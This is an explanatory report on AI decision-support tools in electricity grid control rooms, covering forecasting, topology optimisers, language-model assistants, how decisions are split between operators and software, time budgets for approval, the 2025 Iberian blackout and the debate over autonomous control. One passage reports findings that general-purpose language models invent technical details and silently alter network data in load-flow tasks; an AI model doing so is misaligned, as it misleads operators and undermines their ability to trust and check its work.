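# Human-in-the-loop AI in energy control rooms: dividing decisions, checking advice and organising the team

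## How a grid control room works and where AI advice enters it

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to cities, heavy industry and local distribution networks. The company that runs the grid is called a transmission system operator (TSO). In much of North America, an independent system operator (ISO) does the same work without owning the lines. Both work from a control room, where a few people on shift, called operators, watch the network day and night and step in when something approaches a limit.

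Operators have monitored and controlled the grid through computers for decades. In the past few years, grid companies have begun to add software that learns from data, or searches through thousands of options, and gives the operator a forecast, a warning or a proposed action. A decision-support tool is software that analyses the grid's state and proposes actions, which a person decides on and carries out. Its value depends as much on the operator as on the model, because the operator has to judge quickly whether the advice is right.

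### A shift in the control room

Control rooms differ from company to company, but the jobs in them are much alike. One operator looks after the network, monitoring which lines and transformers are in service, how much each carries, and whether voltages are within range. Another keeps generation and demand in balance, using the system's frequency (50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America) to judge the result. A shift supervisor runs the room. Larger companies add an engineer who runs studies for the others, while small ones give several of these jobs to one person.

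Operators spend a good part of the shift talking to people outside the control room. Before switching a line near a border, they telephone the neighbouring TSO. They call power stations when their output has to change, and repair crews before the crews touch a line. They also talk to distribution companies, market operators and the regional centres that coordinate several TSOs. In *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) expect this communication to increase, since each construction project requires outages on the existing grid and each outage puts more people on site. The authors work at the French TSO RTE, the Dutch TSO TenneT, the research institute EPRI and Delft University of Technology.

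The operator's main instrument is the energy management system. Its data-collection layer, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), brings in measurements and switch positions from the substations every few seconds and sends commands back. Some measurements are missing or wrong, so a program called the state estimator works out the most plausible consistent picture of the whole grid. A power-flow simulation uses that picture to compute how much power each line carries. Contingency analysis then repeats the simulation many times, each time leaving out one piece of equipment, and lists the cases that would break a limit. Engineers can run the same simulations on a copy of the grid model to test an action before anyone takes it. They often call the copy a digital twin when it is fed by live measurements.

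Much of the control room's work is already automated. Automatic generation control adjusts power stations to hold the frequency, relays reconnect a line after a brief fault, and the security assessment starts by itself. Marot and colleagues reported in 2022 that most control centres still relied on operators for switching, studying the network before planned outages, dealing with unplanned ones, and a lot of logging and reporting. They see logging and reporting as the natural work to automate next, because it takes concentration and operators learn nothing about the state of the grid from it.

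Alarms add to operators' workload. Each upgrade of protection equipment tends to send more of them to the control room, and bad weather brings a surge. Kroposki puts such a surge at 1,000 alarms an hour in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States. Operators cope partly by drawing on experience. Kroposki explains this with the psychologist Gary Klein's account of rapid expert decisions, in which the operator recognises the pattern as similar to an earlier case, checks the remembered remedy with a study or simulation, and then acts. AI can advise at any of these points by sorting the alarms, finding the similar case, running the study or proposing the remedy.

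### Contingencies, congestion and remedial actions

A contingency is the unexpected loss of a piece of equipment, such as a line or a generator. N-1 security is the rule that the grid must stay within its limits after any single contingency. Operators therefore have to consider flows that would occur only after a contingency.

Three lines, A, B and C, run side by side from a windy region in the north to a city in the south. They are electrically alike, so power divides equally among those in service. Line A is older and can carry 400 MW, while B and C can carry 1,000 MW each. Together, the lines are carrying 900 MW south.

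| Situation | Line A (limit 400 MW) | Line B (limit 1,000 MW) | Line C (limit 1,000 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines in service | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Line A fails | out | 450 | 450 |
| Line B fails | **450, above limit** | out | 450 |
| Line C fails | **450, above limit** | 450 | out |
| 100 MW of generation moved south, then B fails | 400 | out | 400 |
| A switched out in advance | out | 450 | 450 |
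| A switched out in advance, then B fails | out | out | 900 |

With everything in service, line A runs at three quarters of its limit, but the failure of either B or C would push it above that limit, to 450 MW. The grid therefore has congestion, which means that a line or transformer carries more than its limit or would do so after a contingency. The operator needs a remedial action, a step that removes the congestion, and can choose between two types.

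Redispatch changes generation. If northern wind farms produce 100 MW less and a southern power station 100 MW more, only 800 MW has to travel, and line A ends up exactly at its limit after the loss of B. The TSO pays for this. A topological action changes the network's connections instead. Here the operator can switch line A out, after which B or C alone could carry the whole 900 MW. This costs almost nothing, and it works even though it removes a line, because A was the weak line at risk of overloading. It also leaves less redundancy, since a second failure would now cut the corridor, whereas with all three lines in service some connection would survive.

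In practice, operators more often change the topology inside a substation, where lines meet on thick conductors called busbars. An operator can move some lines from one busbar to another and open the switch between the two, which splits the substation electrically and sends power along different routes. A single substation can have so many possible configurations that Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, had to cap their list at 2^23, about 8.4 million. They measure congestion by finding how far each line's largest flow under any contingency would exceed its limit, then adding up the excesses. In the example, line A contributes 450 − 400 = 50 MW and the other lines nothing, so the score is 50. Switching A out, or moving the 100 MW, brings it to zero.

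Operators and planners go through this exercise in several stages. The day before, once the market has settled who will generate, planners forecast the next day's flows and prepare remedial actions. During the day, they repeat the work with newer forecasts. In real time, the operator handles whatever the plans missed, sometimes within minutes. Kroposki sees the greatest need for help in that last stage, when the grid is in an abnormal state and the operator has to bring it back to normal.

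Day-ahead work is heavy in Europe because the market accounts for bottlenecks between price zones but not within them, and the TSO has to resolve the internal ones afterwards. Congestion management in Germany, which shares a price zone with Luxembourg, cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to Westerbeck and colleagues. Planners look for topological actions first because redispatch costs money. They have only about 45 minutes in the German process and under 30 in the Belgian one, and they rely on experience to find candidate actions.

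### The kinds of AI tool and how far each has got

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in the control room. ERCOT, the ISO that manages about 90 per cent of Texas's electric load, has two machine-learning forecasts in its real-time analysis software (ERCOT, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). One predicts how much charge the system's batteries hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible loads will draw. Both update every hour and cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, the next day in hourly steps, and the next week. The tools average the results of several models, and a neural network supplies an extra forecast for some extreme weather. A companion tool for finding the faulty inputs behind odd market prices was still in development in August 2025.

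A forecast determines what the operator studies, so it is a form of advice, though it is easy to overlook because it proposes no action. In the three-line example, a forecast of 780 MW from the north would lead the operator to find the grid secure, with 390 MW on line A after the loss of B, and nobody would prepare a remedy for the 900 MW that came.

Optimisers go further and search for remedial actions. Westerbeck and colleagues built one at Elia Group, whose TSOs run the Belgian grid and part of the German one. It uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidate topologies, scores the results, and keeps good solutions at different levels of switching effort, so that the planner can choose between bold and cautious plans. To score tens of thousands of candidates a second, it uses a simplified linear power-flow calculation, the DC approximation. A full AC calculation,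 which also covers voltages, then filters the remaining candidates. The whole run takes less than 15 minutes. Somebody still has to judge the machine's proposals, so it makes little difference to the person at the desk that a genetic algorithm learns nothing and that some people may not consider it AI.

That judgement matters because the optimiser checks its proposals against static limits only. People have to study short-circuit currents and dynamic stability (whether the grid settles down again after a disturbance) themselves, and the 15-minute ceiling is meant to leave them time for this review. In May 2026, operational planners at two European TSOs were evaluating the tool, and TenneT has developed its own decision-support tool for topological actions, GridOptions. Large-scale deployment of topology optimisers is still limited.

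Reinforcement learning is another approach to the same problem. It trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, on a simulated grid and rewards it for keeping the grid within limits. All the heavy computation happens during training, so the trained agent can propose an action almost at once, which would suit real-time use better than a 15-minute search. However, this speed holds only for grid states resembling those in its training, and a control room needs help most in unusual states. Researchers develop these agents largely on benchmark grids, such as those of the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. ERCOT named reinforcement learning among possible methods for future tools and reported none in use.

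Language-model assistants are the newest AI tools for control rooms and are developing the fastest. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text from patterns in the text it was trained on. On its own, it performs poorly at grid engineering. *PFAgent*, a 2026 paper on an assistant for power-flow studies, cites earlier findings that general-purpose models invent technical details and silently alter network data even in simple load-flow tasks. Developers have responded by using separate software for the calculations. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, sort the resulting assistants into two groups. Some let the operator ask questions about documents, alarms and records in ordinary language, while others use the model to choose a grid simulation, fill in its inputs and explain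 the results.

The clearest example in daily service comes from the group that works with documents and records. The California ISO (CAISO) receives requests to take lines and generators out of service for maintenance, and a wrong or incomplete request can cause trouble on the day of the outage. In 2025 it began a pilot with the software vendor OATI to have a language model check these requests. In CAISO's own account, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan said that the suggestions would stay advisory and operators would still make the final decision. Much of the help was clerical. In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, an OATI spokesman gave the example of an assistant that picks the three documents that matter for an outage out of hundreds of procedures.

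By 2026 the system was in production. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that CAISO, as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. The software now checks more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. It also monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, and the article reports the time saved but not how many errors the software missed or wrongly flagged. The advice helps people prepare the grid's schedule, well before an operator opens a switch.

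Most AI work closer to the operator's desk is on trial or in the laboratory. EPRI (2026) offers a public demonstration of aLLarMa, an assistant that answers questions about alarms and the surrounding network and can now suggest basic actions. EPRI is also developing Raphson, which runs batches of grid studies after an engineer approves the scope. The National Laboratory of the Rockies has prototypes that combine a language model with a digital twin. In one mock-up, the software prompts the operator with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to rerun the power flow or redispatch generation. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) describes a research system that connects language models to PSS®E, an established commercial simulator. Mylonas and colleagues tested another research system, an assistant with an approval gate, on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid.

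Larson (2026) reported in July, in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding more AI tools to support operators in real time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to test AI from Amazon Web Services in its own grid operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

Security rules affect which AI tools can move from the laboratory into the control room. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's large grids, including a set on protecting critical infrastructure. Kroposki reads that set as currently ruling out cloud services, but a panel described by Khuhro heard that ways to build compliant cloud applications for control rooms have been demonstrated. The disagreement matters because the strongest language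 models run in their makers' data centres. EPRI and the National Laboratory of the Rockies have both designed for the stricter reading by using models that can run on a company's own machines.

Surveys of utilities show much more intention to use AI than actual use. National Grid Partners, the investment arm of the utility National Grid, questioned 166 utility leaders in 2025, Utility Dive reported. Ninety-six per cent called AI a strategic priority, but 4 per cent said their company had a mature, well-funded programme, according to Industrial News' *Utilities get the message about innovation and AI shows survey*. Another 42 per cent planned to deploy AI within two years, for purposes such as regulatory reporting, compliance, worker training and remote equipment monitoring. Those are office and maintenance jobs, and the survey covered utility leaders generally, so the figures are weak evidence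 about control rooms. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which drew on an earlier survey of 110 experts about tools for running networks, concluded that grid companies would have to change how they do research and development to get AI tools sooner without lowering the standard of testing.

Many companies will not develop their own AI tools. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, observe that large utilities can build and test tools, while smaller ones tend to buy products with AI built in and often lack the bargaining power to have them changed. An operator may therefore work with a model that nobody in the company built. The white paper also found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector.

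### The person and the machine

With a human in the loop, an action happens only after a person approves it. For example, software may propose switching out line A, but the line stays in service until the operator agrees. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Automatic generation control, an everyday example, changes the output of power stations every few seconds without waiting for approval, and the operator can suspend it. Protection relays fit neither description because they disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene.

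An operator's approval is a useful check on AI advice only to the extent that the operator understands the situation. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what the grid is doing, why, and what will happen next. In the example, an operator with full situation awareness knows that line A is carrying 300 MW, that wind in the north is causing this flow, and that losing B would overload line A. The operator also knows that the margin will shrink further if the wind picks up towards evening.

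Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. Suppose line C is out for repair but the tool's copy of the grid still shows it in service. The tool recommends switching out line A, as it did last week, and the operator agrees. The north is now connected only by line B. A missing warning can also mislead. Suppose all three lines are in service, but someone has entered line A's limit as 500 MW instead of 400 MW. Losing B or C would put 450 MW on line A, but the tool gives no warning, and the operator may assume the grid is secure.

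An operator who studies the network by hand builds up situation awareness, which would let them catch the mistake about line C. When a tool takes over the study, the operator has more time to check its advice but may know less about the current state of the network. Stewart and colleagues raise the same worry for the whole industry, that people may come to depend on AI for a system they no longer understand.

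## Deciding which decisions stay with the operator

A grid company that adopts a decision-support tool has to settle which decisions the tool makes and which stay with the operator, and it helps to break the operator's task into separate decisions before discussing the tool. To remove an overload, for example, an operator has to decide which measurements to believe, which contingencies to study, whether to act now or wait, which switch to open and whom to telephone first. Software can take over some of these decisions entirely, while others should be made without it, so "the tool advises and the operator decides" is too coarse a rule.

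### Breaking the task into steps

Designers still use the method that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed for deciding which decisions stay with the operator. It splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function gets its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can analyse information automatically and leave every action to a person. The designer judges each level first by its effect on the person (workload, situation awareness, complacency, loss of skill), and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as removing part of it, and can require new coordination.

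An overload at the Dutch TSO TenneT shows the four functions in a control room today. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Koster, 2025), describes how a senior operator saw the loading of one branch of the grid rise to 110 per cent and looked for nearby equipment that could give relief if things got worse. The forecast showed no congestion there. At 120 per cent, alarms confirmed that the overload was serious. The operator thought of two ways to reroute the power and simulated both, but neither relieved the branch enough. Redispatch would have taken too long, and forcing a shutdown carried high risks. The operator then simulated isolating a section of the grid and found that this would clear the overload but give up N-1 security. The operator went ahead and passed the switching sequence to a colleague. With this temporary fix in place,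 the operator arranged redispatch with two producers to cover a surplus of 50 MW. The cause became clear only after that, when it emerged that a plant that had declared an output of 0 MW was producing 70 MW.

Computers acquired almost all the information in this case and did all the calculations. The operator decided which calculations to run, combined the results from separate systems, and chose the action, and people carried it out. The control room's systems held both figures for the plant, 0 and 70 MW, but nobody had set them up to compare the two. Koster suggests that AI could make such comparisons continuously. That would automate more of the analysis and leave the choice of action with the operator.

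### Assistance, teaming and autonomy

In practice, the settings for the four functions tend to come in standard combinations. The European research project AI4REALNET, in which TenneT and the French TSO RTE work with railway companies, air traffic managers and universities, distinguishes three. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls the most cautious one "AI-assisted full human control". In this assistance mode, the software gathers and combines information and may recommend what to do, but the operator takes and carries out every decision.

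Their "joint human-AI decision-making" corresponds to teaming mode, in which information flows both ways and the operator and the software refine a plan together. The framework goes further and allows both to observe, decide and act independently, which works only if each can tell what the other is doing, when and how. If the two are meant to learn from each other, Leyli-abadi and colleagues think it may be better to limit automation of the last step, so that the software offers specific advice and the operator accepts, rejects or modifies it.

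In "full AI-based control", the autonomous mode, the software performs complete functions by itself. Each function is simple enough for the operator to understand without knowing its internal workings, and the operator combines functions to get a job done, ideally without having to intervene in those workings. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes railway rescheduling systems that detect a problem on the line, choose a new plan for the trains and carry it out, while supervisors review the results and adjust settings such as the length of delay that triggers a change.

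A human is always in the loop in assistance mode, but at best on the loop in autonomous mode. The term "teaming mode" doesn't specify the human's role because the framework would let the software act too, so the company still has to list the actions that need approval.

One control room can use different modes at once. Automatic generation control already runs autonomously in rooms where operators do all the switching themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that no single division of decisions suits every case and that designers have to reconsider it for each field and operating situation. They also want companies to move to more advanced modes in stages. TenneT's GridOptions works only in assistance mode, and they think it has to prove reliable, robust and explainable before TenneT tries anything more advanced.

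### Five tests for each decision

**Time available.** Every remedial action has a deadline and a lead time, which is the delay between the decision and its effect. Mussi and colleagues subtract the lead time from the deadline to get the "last time to decide". Suppose a forecast shows congestion from 18:00. If redispatch takes two hours to arrange, the operator has to decide on it by 16:00. If switching takes five minutes, that decision can wait until 17:55. A better wind forecast that arrives at 17:00 can inform the switching decision but comes too late for redispatch. If the last time to decide falls before a person could have understood the problem, the operator can't approve the action on the spot and the company needs another arrangement.

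Decisions differ in how easily they can be reversed. An operator who has switched out a line can usually switch it back in, though some equipment needs a pause between operations. A power station that has shut down may need hours to start again. Running a calculation changes nothing on the grid, so analysis is the easiest step to automate, provided that somebody would notice a wrong result.

**Size of the possible harm.** The size of the switch is a poor guide to the harm it could cause. Opening one line may be harmless on a quiet night but leave a city dependent on a single remaining circuit on a stormy afternoon. Switching can also hurt people directly. Koster notes that even routine switching requires coordination with staff on site, because maintenance crews may be working close by. Any assessment also has to include the harm of doing nothing, which grows while the operator deliberates.

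When the best action depends on which plausible forecast proves correct, the operator should keep the options open, because an early choice may turn out to be wrong. The operator has less to judge if the same action is best under every forecast. A tool can test this itself by repeating its search on several forecasts and showing where the best actions differ.

**Knowledge the model lacks.** Operators learn things by telephone that no database contains, for example that a repair crew is running late or that a neighbouring TSO is about to switch a line. A decision that depends on such knowledge should stay with the operator, unless someone can enter it into the model in time. This test can also favour the model. In the overload that Koster watched, the decisive fact was already in the data, but the operator needed time to find it.

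The tests give different answers for different steps of one task. Take the corridor of lines A, B and C, in which the loss of B or C would overload A:

| Step | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Collect flows, switch positions and forecasts | Software, with additions from the operator | Too much data for a person, but crews and neighbours report by telephone |
| Find the contingencies that break a limit | Software, continuously | The calculation changes nothing on the grid and has to be repeated all day |
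| Choose between switching out A and moving generation | Operator, from the tool's proposals | The actions differ in cost and redundancy, and forecasts may change |
| Open line A's switches | Operator, with staff on site | People may be near the equipment, and the corridor loses a line |
| Disconnect a line after a short circuit | Protection relay | Damage occurs within a fraction of a second |

The tests can also conflict. A decision that must be made within a few minutes and could cause great harm requires both speed and care. No setting of the four functions provides enough of both at that moment, so the operator has to make part of the decision earlier.

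### Three patterns from TenneT's control room

TenneT and Delft University of Technology have worked out how this could look at different lead times. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) began with two sessions in a TenneT control room, where senior and regional operators thought aloud about their work. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how far they could trust the forecast. A day ahead, they have plenty of time but a poor forecast, while in real time they know what the grid is doing but have almost no time to respond. The hours in between are best for planning, because forecasts have become usable and most remedies are still available.

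The evidence for this is thin but plausible. The sessions in Koster's thesis covered the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, in a room that runs part of the regional 150 and 110 kV grid. Koster observed eight operators and talked directly with four. Security rules prohibited recordings, and Koster saved questions for quiet moments, so the operators explained some of their fastest decisions afterwards. Nobody measured uncertainty or time pressure. Still, few people who have worked a shift would be surprised that uncertainty and time pressure move in opposite directions, and the designs depend on little more than that.

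The researchers used the Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson published in 2021, to describe who should do what. It lays out a task like a musical score. Time runs from left to right, and marks show when the person or the software perceives something, decides or acts. The height of each mark shows how abstract the work is, on six levels. For the corridor, these would be, from lowest to highest, the position of line A's switches (physical), the specific switching plan (implementation), a reusable type of plan for relieving the corridor (generic), the trade-off between cost and redundancy (values), the aim of keeping the grid secure (goals), and the operator's view of what kind of situation this is (frames). If all the operator's marks were on the lowest level, the operator would only be carrying out physical actions for the software.

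The first of the three patterns applies in real time, after an unexpected outage. The software detects the outage and the broken limit and flags them as urgent. The operator decides to act, looks at the plans already on file and narrows the problem, for instance by choosing one region and asking for an answer within five minutes. The software then searches within those bounds. Because one element has already failed, it looks for plans that would still work if another failed (engineers call this N-2). It shows the options with their trade-offs, and the operator picks one plan and has it carried out.

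During the day, the operator and the software build a plan step by step. The software forecasts congestion and proposes an initial set of plans. In the researchers' example, the operator notices that one substation configuration appears in most of the effective plans, fixes it, and asks for the best accompanying change at a second substation. Some congestion remains, so the operator fixes both substations and requests another search, which returns results for two scenarios. The operator then adopts a staggered set of actions to use as conditions tighten. The software keeps recalculating on new forecasts and alerts the operator when the grid moves outside the plan's limits.

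In this third pattern, the work takes place a day ahead and is mostly exploration. The software presents four forecasts, all showing congestion but in different places and of different severity. The operator recognises the weather as the reason, picks two forecasts that differ in a relevant way and asks for plans for each. The operator then has the software test each forecast's plans against the other forecast to find actions that help in both. After another round of refinement, the operator has a robust plan but deliberately holds off on carrying it out, because there is still time to see how the weather develops.

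In all three patterns, the operator sets the direction and makes the final choice, but the amount of judgement involved varies a great deal. A day ahead, the operator questions what the problem is. In real time, when a bad choice would do damage soonest, the operator only sets a few bounds and picks from a list. Koster and colleagues have so far taken the patterns only as far as a prototype screen. They report no trial in which operators using a pattern decided faster, chose better plans or caught more of the software's mistakes. They also warn that operators who can order new searches at will may soon have many results to manage.

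### A time budget for one overload

Whether an operator has time to approve an action in real time is partly a matter of arithmetic. A line can carry more than its limit for a short while because the metal takes time to heat up and sag. If the overload lasts too long, protection equipment disconnects the line. Suppose a line can tolerate an overload for 15 minutes. The figures below are illustrative, and a company should replace them with times from its own control room.

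| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Software or operator detects the overload | 1 | 1 |
| Model searches for remedies | 2 | 3 |
| Operator reviews the proposals | 4 | 7 |
| Simulation check of the chosen plan | 2 | 9 |
| Telephone call and switching | 5 | 14 |
| Left over | 1 | 15 |

The operator must decide by minute 10 and is ready to do so at minute 9. A single unanswered telephone call could use up the spare minute. The five-minute limit on the search in TenneT's real-time pattern would be too long here, because a search that took all five minutes would bring the total to 17 minutes.

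Suppose a second line overloads at minute 3, just as the operator starts to review the first set of proposals. It can also withstand the overload for 15 minutes, so its deadline is minute 18. The software detects the overload and searches for remedies in the background, but the operator is busy until minute 14. Reviewing, checking and switching take another 11 minutes, so the second remedy takes effect at minute 25, seven minutes late. If a colleague takes over the telephone call and the switching, the operator can turn to the second problem at minute 9 and finish at minute 20, still two minutes late. Koster notes that congestion events can follow each other closely or coincide, so a time budget for a single overload is too optimistic to use when deciding who approves what.

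A faster model would hardly help, because the operator's attention is the bottleneck. Even if the search took no time, the operator working alone would finish the second case at minute 23. Review and execution take the most time. Remote switching could shorten execution and still leave the approval with the operator, as long as nobody on site has to confirm that it is safe. Cutting the review is easier but more dangerous, because it removes the step that might catch a bad proposal. The software also cannot simply prepare both answers in parallel, because the first remedy changes the flows, and a plan for the second line that ignores this may be wrong.

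Approving an action in advance lets the operator review it at a quieter time. In the corridor example, planners know that losing line B would push A above its 400 MW limit. They can propose that the operator then open A, leaving C to carry the whole flow. This makes sense only if the corridor's flow is between 800 and 1,000 MW, because below that range A would not be overloaded after the loss of B, and above it C could not carry the load alone. The operator therefore approves opening A only if B has failed, C is in service, the flow is within that range, and no other plan has changed the surrounding grid since the approval.

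When B fails, the operator spends one minute confirming those conditions instead of six minutes reviewing and simulating. With no new search needed, the first overload ends at minute 7. If the second line also has a prepared plan, the operator deals with it by minute 13, with five minutes to spare. The corridor then depends on a single line, so the operator still has to find a more lasting remedy.

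Advance approval depends on the conditions attached to each plan, and some may be missing because nobody thought of them. An operator who approves twenty plans in the morning may also remember few of them in the afternoon. The company also has to specify whether a person or the software triggers an approved plan once its conditions are met. If the software does, the operator has moved from in the loop to on the loop, even though they signed every plan.

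### Events too fast for approval

Some events leave no time even to confirm a prepared plan. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal suffered a complete blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, set up a panel of experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives this sequence:

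| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

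The sequence took 24 seconds, with only five between the second loss of generation and the separation from the neighbouring grids. Under the time budget, the operator would still have been detecting the problem.

The cause was excessive voltage. Grid companies hold voltage down partly with equipment that absorbs reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Many of the generators that disconnected had been absorbing it, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators connected and disconnected these by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, and the operators could not connect the rest in time.

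The sequence of events does not support a general case for more automation in Spain. Spain and Portugal's automatic schemes for disconnecting customers when the frequency falls worked as intended, but they could not stop the collapse because the voltage was too high, and removing load from lightly used lines tends to raise it further. The disconnections that drove the cascade were also automatic. An automatic action with the wrong setting can spread a failure faster than any person could, and the panel found that many generators' protection settings departed from the requirements or did not match the needs of the grid.

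For events on this timescale, people make the decisions beforehand. Engineers choose the voltage at which a reactor connects itself, regulators set requirements for generators, and somebody checks that the equipment meets them. The panel recommends better voltage control by generators and defence schemes that can handle rapid voltage changes. None of these measures requires a learning model in the control room, and ENTSO-E stresses that the solutions are already technically feasible.

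Operators did have a role earlier in the day. Voltages had varied noticeably from 10:30, two hours before the collapse, and connecting reactors helped to steady them until 12:32. According to pv magazine, the panel found that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. A tool that displayed this gap would have helped with the first of the four steps, acquiring information, while people could still act on it. The panel identified many interacting causes, so it is impossible to say whether operators with such a tool would have prevented the blackout.

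### The dispute over autonomous control

Hardly anyone wants a person to approve the opening of a protection relay, and few want software to decide which city loses power. The dispute is mainly about the decisions in between, those with minutes or hours to spare.

People who favour more autonomy point out that control rooms face a growing number of decisions. Wind and solar power make flows less predictable, grids run closer to their limits, and a control room cannot add desks indefinitely. Software works at the same pace day and night and can consider thousands of actions at once. If it has proved reliable at a task, they argue, compulsory approval adds delay and sometimes an error, because a tired person may reject a good plan. An operator who has seconds to approve each of fifty proposals also has little control, so it would be more honest to automate the routine cases and leave the operator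 time for the unusual ones. The second overload in the time budget supports this argument, because the operator's attention ran out long before the computer's capacity did.

The best-known statement of the opposite view in this field is *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE's research laboratory. They accepted much of the diagnosis. They expected the data that operators must consider to grow a hundredfold or more, and they wanted operators to use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility as they did then. But they rejected a fully autonomous grid because running such a system requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and the ability to explain what happened, which they thought only humans could reasonably provide. Their assistant was meant to strengthen the judgement of operators, who would remain responsible.

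Marot and colleagues also argued that if a persuasive system does operators' studies and problem-solving for them, operators may lose the expertise they need when the system fails. The cases left to them will be the hardest, so automation requires better operators while taking away their practice. The researchers therefore called for regular training and continued problem-solving by hand.

Another part has aged less well. In 2020 they described deep learning as fast intuition that could not reason about causes, which left deliberate thinking to the human. AI models have since become much better at multi-step reasoning, so a company should not divide work on the assumption that they cannot do it. The argument from responsibility still holds, because it would apply even to a model that reasoned better than the operator. A point about authority also still holds. Koster explains that Dutch grid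 operators normally ask producers to reduce output and pay them for it, but in an emergency can order a plant to do so without the producer's consent. A TSO that lets software issue such an order gives it the power to command other companies, and faster calculation alone does not justify that.

Supporters and opponents of autonomy differ most over what evidence justifies handing a task to software. Supporters would hand it over once the software performs it as well as the operator does. Opponents also want to know what happens when the software falls short, and who will then be able to take over. AI4REALNET's framework likewise requires its most automated mode to be able to fall back to less automation after a fault and let people intervene in detail. The choice of mode therefore affects how a grid company staffs its control room. If software manages the corridor by itself, the shift still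 needs someone who can take over lines A, B and C by hand at short notice, and that person needs to spend regular hours doing so while the software is working well.

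## Organising the team that builds and owns the tool

A decision-support tool needs people to choose its purpose, build it, connect it to the control room and keep it working for years. No single profession can do all of that. A machine-learning developer may not know that a crew has to drive to a certain substation to move a switch, and an operator may not know that a model trained on last year's grid can make errors when a new wind farm connects. The team therefore has to agree who decides what, and somebody has to own the tool after the project ends.

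Most of the evidence on organising such teams comes from case reports, usually written by people who took part. None of the accounts from TenneT, AI4REALNET, the American grid company PJM or Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) compares two ways of organising a team for the same task. They are more useful for understanding why a project failed than for working out which arrangement is best.

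### What each discipline supplies

Operators know which alarms they ignore on shift, which neighbouring control room is slow to answer the telephone, and whether anyone could carry out a plan in the time available. Little of this is in a database. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), the US agency CISA and seven other agencies similarly write that rare, dangerous situations are hard to capture in training data, and that people who run the equipment are needed to describe them.

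Power-system engineers know the physics and the grid model. They can tell whether line A's limit of 400 MW still holds on a hot afternoon, and what a simplified power-flow calculation leaves out. Machine-learning developers know what data the AI model was trained on and where it is likely to fail. They are also the most likely to notice when a high test score means only that the test cases closely resembled the training cases.

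Human-factors specialists study how people perceive, think and act when they work with equipment. PNNL's *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid* describes how its group uses interviews, observation and task analysis to document how operators work, independently of their current tools. This is useful because operators asked what they want often describe their current screen with a few improvements. Observers can also spot workarounds that operators no longer notice.

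Control-system security staff decide how data leaves the control network and who can reach the model. ASD's ACSC prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access back in. Developers who learn this only after building a tool with two-way access may have to rebuild it.

Compliance and legal staff know which rules apply, what records the company has to keep and what a contract should contain. The same guidance advises companies to require suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the customer switch those features off. It also recommends a clear policy on whether a supplier may train models on the company's data. A lawyer writing these clauses needs an engineer to explain which features matter.

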